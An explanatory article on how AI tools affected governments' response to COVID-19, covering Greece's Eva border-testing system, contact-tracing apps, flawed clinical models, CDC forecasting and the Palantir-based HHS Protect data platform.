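# Effects of AI on governments' capacity to prevent and respond to global catastrophes

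## What is state capacity, and where do governments fail in catastrophes?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. This includes ordinary work such as collecting taxes and running schools, but catastrophes test it hardest because officials must do unfamiliar things quickly and on a large scale. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast floods, map earthquake damage, track epidemics, screen emergency payments and support military warning. Whether these systems strengthen or weaken a state depends a good deal on what was already limiting its capacity.

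Jennifer Pahlka, a fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, uses nearly the same definition. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), she describes state capacity as the ability to achieve policy goals, and counts the response to COVID-19 among the signs of its decline in rich democracies. She complains that legislatures pass laws that governments then fail to implement.

A government can be strong in one part of state capacity and weak in another. It has to gather information, such as how many people are ill or which bridges still stand. It has to make decisions. Strictly speaking, this comes before carrying them out, but officials have nothing to carry out if the cabinet cannot agree. It has to deliver vaccines, tents and payments to the people who need them. It has to raise money and spend it without losing too much to fraud. And people have to trust the government enough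 to obey it, since no police force is large enough to keep a whole population at home against its will.

A global catastrophe is an event that causes death or disruption on a worldwide scale, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic like COVID-19. Chatham House, a London research institute, gives an official COVID-19 toll of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Some researchers reserve their most serious category for a biological event that damages civilisation itself and perhaps its long-term prospects, a standard COVID-19 hardly meets.

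Most of the AI discussed here is machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from example data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. For example, developers might give a program years of river readings and records of the floods that followed, and the program fits a rule connecting the two. Such programs usually become less accurate when conditions differ from those in the examples, as happens with a new virus. This problem is called distribution shift. A large language model is a machine-learning system that is trained on text and can write, summarise, answer questions and operate other software.

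### The response chain

The response chain is the series of steps from detecting a threat, through assessing it and deciding what to do, to delivering help. AI could be used at every step, though not equally well. For detection, software can search clinic reports or sensor readings for unusual patterns. It will produce some false positives (alarms where nothing is wrong) and some false negatives (real cases that it misses). Because catastrophes have a low base rate (they are rare), even an accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms. For assessment, software can turn satellite images into damage maps, and a language model can summarize field reports. When deciding, ministers may consult a data platform, which is software that joins data from many sources so that officials can search, combine and act on it in one place, but ministers still make the choice. For delivery, AI can screen claims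 or plan routes, but it cannot supply nurses or trucks.

Suppose a government needs 10 days to detect an outbreak, 20 to decide what to do and 30 to carry out the decision. If better surveillance halves the detection time, the government acts on day 55 instead of day 60. This saves only 8 per cent of the time, but it can reduce the number of cases the government faces when it acts by much more, because the epidemic grows during any delay. If cases double every *d* days, acting *s* days sooner multiplies that number by 2^(−*s*/*d*). With a doubling time of 3 days and a saving of 5, that is 2^(−5/3), or about 0.31, so the government faces roughly a third as many cases.

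| Step halved | Days saved | Day of action | Cases at that point, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| Detection | 5 | 55 | 31% |
| Decision | 10 | 50 | 10% |
| Delivery | 15 | 45 | 3% |

So a small gain in detection speed is worth far more than the fraction of total time it saves suggests. But a day saved at any stage is worth the same, and in this example five-sixths of the days are spent on deciding and delivering.

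The example assumes steady doubling, which holds only early in an outbreak. Sixty days at this rate would be twenty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million, and no epidemic keeps that up once people become immune or change their behaviour. With a doubling time of 30 days, the same five-day saving would reduce cases by only 11 per cent. The example also assumes that the five days saved are not lost later. If ministers wait until hospitals are filling, an earlier alarm does not make them act sooner. Floods require a different calculation, because the response does not affect when the water arrives. The remaining steps have to fit into the lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of.

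### Which link failed in COVID-19?

In October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19, the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and Bell, 2019) scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran the project. Their researchers answered 140 questions about each country using only published information. They invited every country to check its entry, and 16 replied, not including the United States or the United Kingdom. The average score was slightly over 40 out of 100 (*Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, CIDRAP, University of Minnesota). The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

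Britain was less prepared for the pandemic than its ranking implied. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry that she chairs, concluded that the country had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone this one. The government had planned for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it the first time they used it. They had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that they could scale up, and responsibility for emergency planning was divided confusingly among many institutions. A score based on published documents can show that a plan exists, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the plan is useful. The index also covered whether countries had exercised their plans. Britain had held exercises, but Hallett found that it had not learned enough from them.

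The failure in early 2020 was largely one of information. Testing was scarce and surveillance poor, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, so decision-makers did not see how far the virus had spread. It became clear only by 13 March that true cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. The mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave, a reduction of 48 per cent according to the British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. That number comes from modelling, and COVID-19 modelling is disputed. The effect is also smaller than the worked example would predict, since seven days at a three-day doubling time should leave only a fifth of the cases. This is probably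 partly because advisory restrictions, in force from 16 March, were already slowing the spread. In this case, better and earlier data might have saved many lives.

That is harder to say of the autumn, when the four governments of the United Kingdom had case counts, scientific advice and experience from the spring. Advisers told the Welsh Government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and it imposed a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later, on 23 October. No detection system would have shortened that delay. Northern Ireland's divided Executive was advised to intervene for six weeks but chose to do so for four. In England, the government introduced weak measures despite warnings. Scotland quickly imposed strict local rules and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

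Compliance with the UK's COVID-19 rules suffered for other reasons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers and officials blurred the line between advice and law, which in some cases made enforcement practically impossible for the police. It also found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined public confidence. But the UK did have successes, and in December 2020 it became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine and begin vaccinating.

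American auditors drew a similar mix of lessons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies on behalf of Congress, which provided about $4.65 trillion for the pandemic response and recovery. GAO's *COVID-19* (2024) groups the lessons under seven headings, only one of which is collecting and sharing data. The others are advance planning, work with partners, clear communication, control of fraud and improper payments, use of existing programmes, and flexible rules. During the emergency, GAO added three areas to its list of high-risk government operations: the health department's leadership and coordination, unemployment insurance, and emergency loans to small businesses. Of its 428 recommendations, 220 were still open in April 2024, so in about half the cases an agency had been told in writing what to fix and had not fully done it. Most of what GAO recommends is organisational,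 although the headings don't show how much harm each problem caused, and data problems also appear under other headings, for instance where lenders could not verify applicants.

### What predicted infections and deaths

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries and territories up to the end of September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate and infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) for factors such as age, season, altitude and income, then tested whether the remaining differences between countries were associated with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the World Health Organization's preparedness evaluation was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

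Higher trust, both in government and between people, was associated with fewer infections, but trust had no association with the fatality ratio. If the association with infections is causal, Denmark's level of trust in government in every country would have meant 12.9 per cent fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8), and Denmark's level of trust between people would have meant 40.3 per cent fewer (24.3 to 51.4). These figures are widely cited but need some care. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and low trust between people is closely associated with inequality and corruption, which may account for some of the 40 per cent. The infection counts are themselves model estimates, and the plausible range for Afghanistan was 507 to 1,111 infections per 1,000 people. About 60 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

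The verdict on preparedness was challenged. Countries that test widely detect more of their deaths, and rich countries, which score well on the index, have older populations. To account for both, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) divided estimated excess deaths in 183 countries by the deaths each country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. Before this age adjustment, the index had a weak positive correlation with excess mortality (0.11). Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have lower excess mortality. The result held after an adjustment for income, but not when the researchers used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Nuzzo and Bell, who co-led the index, also co-wrote the paper.

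The relationship between index scores and death rates also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores were associated with higher death rates early in the pandemic, were not associated with them by the end of 2020, and were associated with lower death rates by July 2021.

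*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, helps explain the disagreement. Across all the countries, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly faded once the researchers separated advanced from emerging economies. The most sensible interpretation of the evidence so far seems to be that the index largely reflects whether a country is rich and well governed, and does little to distinguish countries at a similar level. However, the sample leans towards wealthier countries.

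Jang and colleagues also examined which parts of the index mattered in 2021. Early detection and the risk environment stood out, and the risk environment, which includes political stability, infrastructure and public confidence, had the larger effect. The result for early detection is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve surveillance with AI. The scores for the different parts overlap, so the ranking is rough, but other work points the same way. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, considered many rival explanations together and found that the rule of law was a key one. In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess deaths, much stronger than that of the detection score (−0.25). Bollyky and colleagues, however, found no significant association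 for government effectiveness, which is central to the meaning of state capacity, and the disagreement is unresolved.

There are two general positions on how AI affects state capacity. The first is that AI helps states that are short of staff and knowledge. A ministry with few hydrologists or epidemiologists can use AI to obtain forecasts it could not produce itself, review more reports than its officials have time to read, and process claims faster. Pahlka argues that AI will have to be part of any recovery of state capacity, and worries that rigid procedures will keep agencies from using it. The second position is that AI makes states dependent and brittle. Officials may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) and lose their own skills through lack of practice (deskilling). A ministry may stay with a supplier it would rather leave because switching is too expensive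 (vendor lock-in), and a single fault in a component that many agencies share can stop them all at once (common-mode failure). People who hold the first position are often thinking of ministries that have nobody to do the work, while those who hold the second are often thinking of ministries that have experienced staff and could lose them.

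## Did AI help governments track and contain COVID-19?

The best-documented case of AI helping a government against COVID-19 comes from Greece. The country wanted tourists to return in the summer of 2020, but it could test only about one in six arriving households, and buying and setting up new laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months. From early August to the end of October, it used a program called Eva to decide which travellers to test. Most AI built for the pandemic, however, was never used in government decisions. Researchers published hundreds of models for diagnosing the disease from scans or predicting who would become seriously ill, but early reviews recommended none of them.

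### How Eva chose whom to test

Eva used reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier ones. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021). Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age and sex of the person completing it. Eva sorted travellers into types, which at first were just their countries. Once a week, it used a statistical procedure called LASSO regression to search recent test results for regions whose travellers tested positive more often than others from the same country, and made each such region a separate type. Age and sex never improved the predictions that summer, probably because one person's details stood for a whole household.

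The next step was to estimate the infection rate of each type. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw share of positive tests meant little for a country with few arrivals. Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each type's rate towards the average for similar countries, and pulls harder when there are few tests to go on:

estimated rate = (*a* + *P*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

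Here *P* is the number of positives among the *n* most recent tests of that type. The program fitted *a* and *b* to a whole group of countries, so *a*/(*a* + *b*) is roughly the group's average rate and *a* + *b* works like a number of extra tests. For example, if the group average is 0.2 per cent and *a* + *b* is 300, then *a* is 0.6. A country with 1 positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2 per cent, but its estimate would be 1.6/350, or about 0.46 per cent. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw rate, but its estimate would be 1.9 per cent. The program ignored results more than 16 days old because infection rates changed quickly.

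Eva then divided the day's tests among the types of traveller. It gave each type a score, a version of the Gittins index, that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty around it. The score included uncertainty because testing only the types with the highest estimates, though it would have caught the most infections that day, would have left officials after a few days with no recent results for the other types. They could then have missed a sudden outbreak in a country that had looked fairly safe. The program assigned one test to the type with the highest score, reduced the uncertainty for that type as if the result had come back as expected, recalculated its score, and assigned the next test. It repeated this until it ran out of tests or travellers.

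The program needed the pretended result because laboratories took up to two days to return real ones, and each day's plan had to be fixed in advance. Without this adjustment, it would have given test after test to the same type of traveller. Once the system had settled down, about 40 per cent of tests went to travellers whom a plan aimed only at the highest estimated infection rates would not have tested. These exploratory tests made the average estimated infection rate among the people tested roughly 20 per cent lower than it would have been under such a plan.

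Travellers selected for a test isolated until the result arrived, and the results fed into the next estimates. Officials also used the estimates to choose ten countries to "grey-list", meaning that travellers from there needed a negative test before departure. They made this decision themselves because grey-listing cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39 per cent and they wanted to weigh other considerations.

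### How much Eva gained

Random testing, Greece's original plan, would have caught 54 per cent as many infected travellers as Eva did in August and September. Bastani and colleagues also compared Eva with three policies that test travellers in proportion to published statistics for their country of origin, as the European Union had proposed.

| Alternative policy | Infections found, as a share of Eva's: August–September | October |
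|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54% | 73% |
| By cases per head | 69% | 92% |
| By deaths per head | 73% | 89% |
| By share of tests positive | 80% | 87% |

Bastani and colleagues estimated these by reweighting Eva's results, since Greece never ran the alternatives. If Eva tested 60 per cent of the arrivals of some type and found 12 infections, a policy that tested 20 per cent of them would have found about 4. The method is sound here because Eva picked travellers at random within each type, so those it tested were a fair sample of that type. Border agents chose only 0.6 per cent of arrivals for testing at their own discretion, and the analysis leaves those out. However, the people who built Eva also evaluated it, and several of them sat on the Greek COVID-19 taskforce.

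Eva's advantage over random testing shrank in October because arrivals fell and Greece could test 31 per cent of them instead of 18. Targeting helps most when tests are scarce and doesn't help when there are enough for everyone. Random testing of 18 per cent of arrivals should find about 18 per cent of the infected, so Eva, which found 1.85 times as many, caught only about a third even at its best. Early grey-listing kept out more infected travellers, equal to an estimated 6.7 per cent of the number Eva caught. Nobody has measured how many infections these measures prevented inside Greece, and the country went back into lockdown when the tourist season ended.

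Perhaps the more important gain was in information. Bastani and colleagues trained models on each country's published cases, deaths and testing figures to separate high-risk from low-risk countries, as classified by Eva's estimates. Four of the models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Published case counts also typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers. This evidence suggests that governments that set border rules from published figures had little information about which countries' travellers were currently high-risk.

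Eva depended on a large testing operation. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, lists the resources used for Eva's roughly 5,400 tests a day: 120 teams of doctors and nurses, 200 firefighters and police officers, 32 laboratories, and couriers to carry samples from remote islands. The designers met officials twice a week and chose methods they could explain to people without technical training. The software helped a state that could already deliver tests get more out of each one, but a country without the laboratories would have gained little from it.

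### A contact-tracing app with little AI in it

In September 2020, the government launched the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales to automate part of contact tracing. The app used Bluetooth signals to estimate how close two phones had been and for how long. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, it alerted other users whose calculated risk passed a threshold. The app was mostly ordinary software that followed rules its designers had set.

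*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months. About 16.5 million people, or 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million alerts. Some 6 per cent of the people alerted went on to develop symptoms and test positive, much the same share as among contacts found by human tracers. A model based on those figures put the number of cases averted at 284,000, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000, and a comparison of neighbouring areas with different levels of use put it at 594,000 (317,000 to 914,000). The second method is more open to confounding, because areas where many people installed the app may also have been more careful in other ways, but both estimates are well above zero. The app used almost no machine learning, and its effect depended on people being able to get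 a test and afford to stay at home.

Evidence this strong was uncommon. AlgorithmWatch spent a year monitoring automated systems introduced during the pandemic, and its *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report* (2021) concluded that too many came into use with no evidence that they worked and almost no transparency.

### Why the clinical models failed

In early 2020, hospitals badly needed quick ways to diagnose patients and predict who would deteriorate, and researchers rapidly developed models to help. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) screened 4,909 titles that had appeared by 7 April 2020 and found 51 studies describing 66 models. Of these, 47 were for diagnosis (34 of them using medical images), 16 predicted the course of the illness, and three predicted risk in the general population. Wynants and colleagues rated every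 model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use, though later versions of the review identified a few promising models.

Many of the models had excellent reported results, and some diagnostic ones scored above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that the model always ranks an infected patient above an uninfected one. Wynants and colleagues thought such figures were probably optimistic because many studies had the same flaws. Researchers often used uninfected patients for comparison who were unlike those a doctor would need to tell apart from infected ones. Some studies left out patients who had neither died nor recovered by the end, which distorts the estimated risk. Many models were overfitted, meaning that they reflected chance patterns in a small sample. One model for severe disease in children was based on 105 patients, only 8 of whom had severe disease, and its perfect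 score came from testing it on the same patients used to build it. Researchers also rarely checked calibration, such as whether about 20 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent went on to have the outcome.

Another review, Roberts and colleagues' *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), focused on chest X-rays and CT scans. It found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, kept 415 after a first screening, and examined the 61 that passed a quality check. The 2021 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 62. None of the models was of potential clinical use. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* describes one model whose only useful ability was telling children from adults.

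That kind of error is called shortcut learning. Developers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy images from another, so a program could score well by recognising which collection an image came from rather than examining the lungs. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that shortcuts accounted for most of the performance of models trained in the usual way, and that these models did poorly on other data. Developers usually guard against this by testing a model on images from elsewhere, but the paper warns that this may not be enough, since the same shortcut can exist in both sets of images.

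Eva differed from the imaging models in the source of its data more than in the sophistication of its methods. Greece used recent test results from travellers to guide testing of later arrivals at the same airports, always with some random selection, so the travellers Eva learned from were similar to those it was applied to. The imaging models were trained on whatever images were available. Because the reviews examined publications, they don't show how many hospitals relied on a bad model. The main harm may have been wasted effort at a time when effort was scarce.

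### What forecasts could and could not see

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, did use forecasting models, though that does not mean the models were good. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which universities, companies and private individuals sent weekly predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 the hub had collected forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some used machine learning, while others simulated the spread of infection or extended recent trends.

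Each week the hub combined the teams' forecasts into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. For cases, every team submitted a range of possible outcomes with probabilities attached, and the ensemble took the median at each probability level. One team's extreme forecast has little effect on a median, and the errors of different teams partly cancel out.

The evaluators scored forecasts on both their accuracy and how realistic their stated uncertainty was, with lower scores being better. For a range meant to contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time, the score is the width of the range plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a team predicts 800 to 1,200 deaths and 1,250 people die, its score is 400 + 40 × 50, or 2,400. A wider range of 600 to 1,400 would have scored 800. The full measure, the weighted interval score, combines several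 such ranges with the error of the central estimate. The evaluators compared each model with a baseline that repeats last week's number with a margin of uncertainty.

The ensemble predicted deaths well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 28 models over 79 weeks, including two naive baselines. The ensemble had 39 per cent less error than the main baseline and was the only model to beat that baseline in every state and territory, although it was seldom the best model for any single prediction. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time. More kinds of data did not guarantee better forecasts, as three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

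Forecasts quickly became less accurate the further ahead they went. The error at four weeks was about 76 per cent greater than at one week. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times those at one week. The models also tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, because most of them in effect continued the recent trend.

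Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people get tested before they die, so case counts help predict deaths. Officials deciding on restrictions would most like to know future case numbers, but these have no such early signal. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. At state level, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges contained the actual number less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, even the one-week-ahead forecasts had 95 per cent ranges that missed the actual number in most places.

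One entrant did better than the hub's ensemble on most measures. Its developers described it as a combination of three machine-learning models, whose weights they set by hand each week after looking at recent performance. It stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how well it would have done in the hardest period to forecast. Its developers' descriptions were also too brief for Lopez and colleagues to tell whether its accuracy came from the models, the data or the human judgement.

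A forecast that keeps up with a steady epidemic helps a government order supplies and plan hospital shifts, but it does much less to help officials notice a new wave sooner. Forecasts were also worst for small counties, where local officials could have made the most use of them.

### The dispute over the 23,000 deaths

A model of what would have happened under a different policy can't be checked against the outcome, as a forecast can within weeks, so the wording used to report its results matters more. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's estimate that an earlier lockdown would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths came from such a model, an epidemiological simulation rather than a machine-learning system. In the executive summary of its Module 2 report, the Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" the reduction.

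In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected in a letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026). It wrote that "established" overstated the certainty of a result that rests on assumptions, and that the summary had described the wrong comparison. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, whose evidence supplied the figure, confirmed that the model had started both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore does not isolate the effect of an earlier lockdown, and the voluntary measures cannot explain why the estimated saving was smaller than steady doubling would imply.

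Connah (2026), the inquiry's secretary, replied the same day under the same title, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that the wording was too definitive and noted that the main report had said "estimated" and "could have". He added that the academic paper behind the figure had not made clear how it treated the voluntary measures. The inquiry introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries but stood by its finding, based on all the evidence it had heard, that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Humpherson had not challenged that finding.

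The inquiry had years, expert witnesses and about 800 pages in which to explain the model, but the summary that most people would read still gave a misleading version of it. Ministers in March 2020 had only days to understand the modelling. Better models will not help much if decision-makers are not told the assumptions behind them.

### Newer forecasting and surveillance tools

Large language models might help forecast turning points, because they can use written information that older models could not easily use, such as a new public health order or a report on a variant. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes PandemicLLM, a system that uses policy texts and genetic data on variants alongside the usual counts. PandemicLLM outperformed existing models when tested on 19 months of COVID-19 data from all 50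 American states.

Language models can also write the forecasting software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a Google system that writes a program, scores it, and keeps revising the versions that do best. It produced 14 models that beat the CDC's ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions.

Both results are impressive, but they come from tests on past data. The CDC's ensemble had to forecast in real time, while researchers working afterwards can choose their methods knowing how the season went. A language model's training data may also include information about the weeks it is supposed to predict. A fair comparison would use a season of forecasts submitted in advance, ideally a season with a new variant.

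Surveillance tools have been used more in practice. Many health agencies measure traces of virus in sewage, which can reveal infections in people who never take a test, but Lopez and colleagues describe mixed results from combining wastewater and clinical data to estimate cases. For genetic surveillance, public health laboratories around the world, including the CDC's, used a program called Pangolin to assign virus samples to named variants. Pangolin relied on a machine-learning classifier for much of the pandemic. In 2022 its developers changed the default to a method that doesn't use machine learning and instead places each sample on a family tree of known viruses.

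## What happened when governments ran pandemic data on Palantir's software?

Forecasting and surveillance tools need current data in a common form, and in early 2020 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a good way to supply it. Both governments turned to Palantir, an American data platform company known for its work with intelligence agencies. Officials could soon view data in one place that had been scattered across many systems. It is still unclear whether patients fared better as a result, because neither government compared the response with what would have happened without the software.

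### How a data platform works

A data platform connects to the systems where data already sit, such as hospital records and suppliers' stock lists, and maps their contents to a shared set of objects. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, described this mapping to Parliament's Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Palantir calls its set of objects an "ontology", which might include patients, beds and the relationship between them. For example, one hospital's software might list occupied beds by ward, while another's lists patients who have an admission date but no discharge date. The mapping converts both into records of beds that are free or in use, so an official can count the free beds across both hospitals.

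The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched HHS Protect, which ran on Palantir's software, in April 2020. The system recorded everything its users did and blocked them from datasets they weren't authorized to see, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. Officials used maps, charts and alerts based on the combined data to decide, for example, where to send testing supplies.

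Very little of this is AI. HHS built the platform from eight commercial products, one of them from Palantir. It later added HHS Vision, a $20 million machine-learning component meant to predict how steps such as sending extra masks to nursing homes would affect local outbreaks. HHS Vision did not run on Palantir's software. This history is therefore mainly evidence about data integration, which most AI tools for government depend on.

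Software can't determine how the person who entered a number defined what they were counting. In 2020, American hospitals were unsure what counted as an intensive care bed, and some did not know whether to include beds for newborns. One state told GAO that 80 per cent of hospitals' questions about capacity reporting were about definitions.

### The emergency contracts

In 2006 Congress told HHS to build a national network for sharing outbreak data, but in 2017 GAO found that the department had made little progress. The CDC had more than 100 separate systems for tracking particular diseases, few of which could exchange data. During an Ebola epidemic, the CDC had paid for a platform called DCIPHER, which used Palantir's software. DCIPHER saved staff thousands of hours during a salmonella outbreak and an investigation of lung injuries from vaping, but it ran on the CDC's own servers and could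 not handle the data and users that COVID-19 brought. By April 2020 the CDC had a prototype of a larger platform but was struggling to give outsiders secure access to it. HHS's technology office took over the project and had a working platform five days later.

HHS saved time by awarding Palantir two contracts in April 2020, worth $17.4 million and $7.5 million, without inviting other bids. FedScoop's *HHS cites coronavirus ‘urgency’ in speedy Palantir contract awards* reports that HHS relied on a general justification covering all its emergency purchases. Under that justification, HHS was supposed to provide a record of any competition that had taken place, but it provided none for these contracts. Jose Arrieta, then the department's chief information officer, said that the CDC had already used Palantir's software for DCIPHER and for the prototype, and that it worked well. That was a sensible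 reason at the time, though it also meant that an earlier purchase had largely determined who got the later contracts.

### The July 2020 switch

Until July, hospitals could report their beds and supplies by several routes. One was the National Healthcare Safety Network, a CDC system for tracking infections that patients catch in hospital. Another was a new portal run by TeleTracking, a private contractor separate from Palantir. On 15 July HHS closed the CDC route. Some hospital systems had two days' notice, according to Jercich's *CDC analysis raises questions about HHS COVID-19 patient data tracking system*.

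HHS told GAO that the CDC's hospital data were incomplete. The White House task force had also wanted to add questions about remdesivir, a scarce COVID-19 drug, within four days, and the CDC said it needed longer to comply with a law that limits federal paperwork. TeleTracking could make such changes in days. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, argued that a government in an emergency should enlarge its most robust existing system instead of building a new one. ProPublica cited reporting by the public radio network NPR that HHS had approached TeleTracking directly about the contract and used a process more common for innovative research. HHS called the process a common mechanism.

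The data got worse at first. WHYY's *COVID-19 hospital data system that bypasses CDC plagued by delays, inaccuracies* reported that two weeks after the switch, the co-founder of a tracking website complained that the promised daily updates had never appeared. Louisiana counted more than 1,500 COVID-19 patients in its hospitals when the federal figure for the state was below 700. Nationally, the federal count was higher, with more than 70,000 patients compared with about 56,000 in the count kept by volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project.

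Errors like these could affect treatment, because HHS used hospital data to share out remdesivir. Under the final version of its method,

state's allocation = national supply × (state's COVID-19 inpatients / national COVID-19 inpatients)

Louisiana had at most 1 per cent of the country's patients according to the federal figures, but about 2.7 per cent according to the figures from the state and the volunteers. If HHS had applied the formula to the federal figures that week, Louisiana would have received little more than a third of the amount calculated from the other figures.

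Large discrepancies between HHS Protect and other sources remained in the autumn. *Science* magazine obtained a CDC analysis showing that HHS Protect's figures differed by more than 20 per cent from those of 30 states, and that its inpatient data had been erratic for two months in 21 states. HHS said that state counts would always be lower, because hospitals faced no penalty for failing to report to a state. State counts were consistently lower in 14 states, but in 27 others they were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. *HHS COVID-19 data often diverges with state data*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives an example from 16 November, when HHS Protect showed 71 per cent of Wisconsin's hospital beds full and another federal system showed 91 per cent.

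Figures that swing above and below a state's own count suggest errors or delays in one or both, since a stable difference in definitions should push the count in one direction. The gap doesn't show which count is wrong, and the CDC was hardly neutral, because it had just lost the job of collecting these data.

Hospital reporting eventually improved. In September 2020 the government made it a condition of payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. HHS told GAO that more than 80 per cent of hospitals were reporting by November, and by June 2021 at least 95 per cent were in every state except Alaska and Colorado. When HHS defended the switch in July 2020, it had complained that the CDC's system covered only 85 per cent of hospitals. The July and November figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they don't show that the switch itself improved coverage. The government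 could have attached the same payment rule to the CDC's system.

Palantir caused little of this trouble. A CDC official blamed the data from TeleTracking, which sometimes showed a negative number of patients in a hospital's beds, although HHS said it checked for such errors. HHS gave hospitals short notice, defined terms unclearly and repeatedly changed its questions, which had grown to 116 by June 2021. Hospitals would have struggled with these problems whichever company held the data. Palantir's software combined and displayed the data it received, and critics said little about how well it did that.

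### Who used HHS Protect?

From October 2020, federal teams searched the hospital data for shortages of beds, staff and protective equipment, then contacted the states concerned. By June 2021 they had flagged about 2,600 shortages, according to figures HHS gave GAO.

| Outcome | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State resolved the shortage after an alert | 1,500 | 58% |
| Federal government sent help | 100 | 4% |
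| No action needed | 1,000 | 38% |

Some of the 1,500 shortages would probably have ended without an alert. One state told GAO that its shortages were over by the time HHS called. Another said the data could show false shortages because they left out supplies that hospitals in the same group share. Still, federal teams or supplies arrived in 100 cases, which would be a real benefit if that help would otherwise have come late.

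Most of GAO's interviewees outside the federal government did not use HHS Protect. Epidemiologists needed more detail than it offered. All three states in the audit relied on their own data, and one had an automatic feed that updated bed use every ten minutes. However, GAO picked them from the states certified to report on behalf of their hospitals, which were the most likely to have good systems already. HHS said at least five states relied on HHS Protect, so the audit may understate its value to states with weaker systems.

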